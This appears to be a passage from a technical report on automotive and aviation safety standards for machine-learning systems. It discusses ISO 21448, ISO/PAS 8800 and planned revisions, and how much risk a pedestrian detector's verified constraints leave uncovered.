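ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. It names insufficient specifications and insufficient performance as causes, and it applies to emergency intervention systems such as the pedestrian brake. According to Burton, developers must set a quantitative acceptance criterion and validation targets for each safety goal. The standard also has clauses on how to evaluate the residual risk, what manufacturers should observe during operation, and how they should resolve the problems they find.

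ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is more specific to machine learning. Its table of contents matches the reviewer's questions fairly closely, with clauses on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, refining the definition of the input space, restricting erroneous outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. For the period after release, it covers field data, retraining and renewed approval, and calls for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. It does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so developers still have to justify their choice of constraints and tests.

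ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are in force but under revision. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and has registered a second edition to replace it. ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a series of full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for every kind of AI. Later parts are to refine these requirements for specific methods, including machine learning.

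None of these documents applies to aircraft. Developers of networks like those for ACAS Xu have to consult guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and SAE ARP6983, a joint project with the European body EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324.

### How much risk lies outside the constraints

Proponents of partial specifications argue that each true constraint rules out errors on images that nobody has collected. Constraints also give developers something to verify, and without any specification, developers cannot use about half of ISO 26262's verification methods. The opposing view is that most of the risk lies in behavior the constraints do not cover. Suppose a detector makes 100 hazardous errors in a million encounters, of which 60 break a constraint and 40 break none. A monitor that caught every violation would remove the 60 but leave the 40.

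*The missing link* shows how hard that remainder is to quantify. Its calculation ends with a bound for the stopped car plus an unspecified term for everything else. The paper suggests estimating this term from a list of crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which would leave 0.6 percent. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a network may fail in situations that give people no trouble. The 0.6 percent is also a share of past crashes, so developers would still have to convert it into a crash rate for the automated car.

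The pedestrian detector's constraints are probably insufficient at present, because most of them cannot catch a person whom the detector never reports. Developers can test this by driving with independent reference sensors, recording every hazardous error, and counting those that broke no constraint. If 12 of 30 errors broke none, that would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 23 to 59 percent. The developers would then have to reduce those errors by other means, such as a second sensor, better training data or a lower speed. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing safety argument will be possible until developers restrict where the system may operate or how often it must be available.
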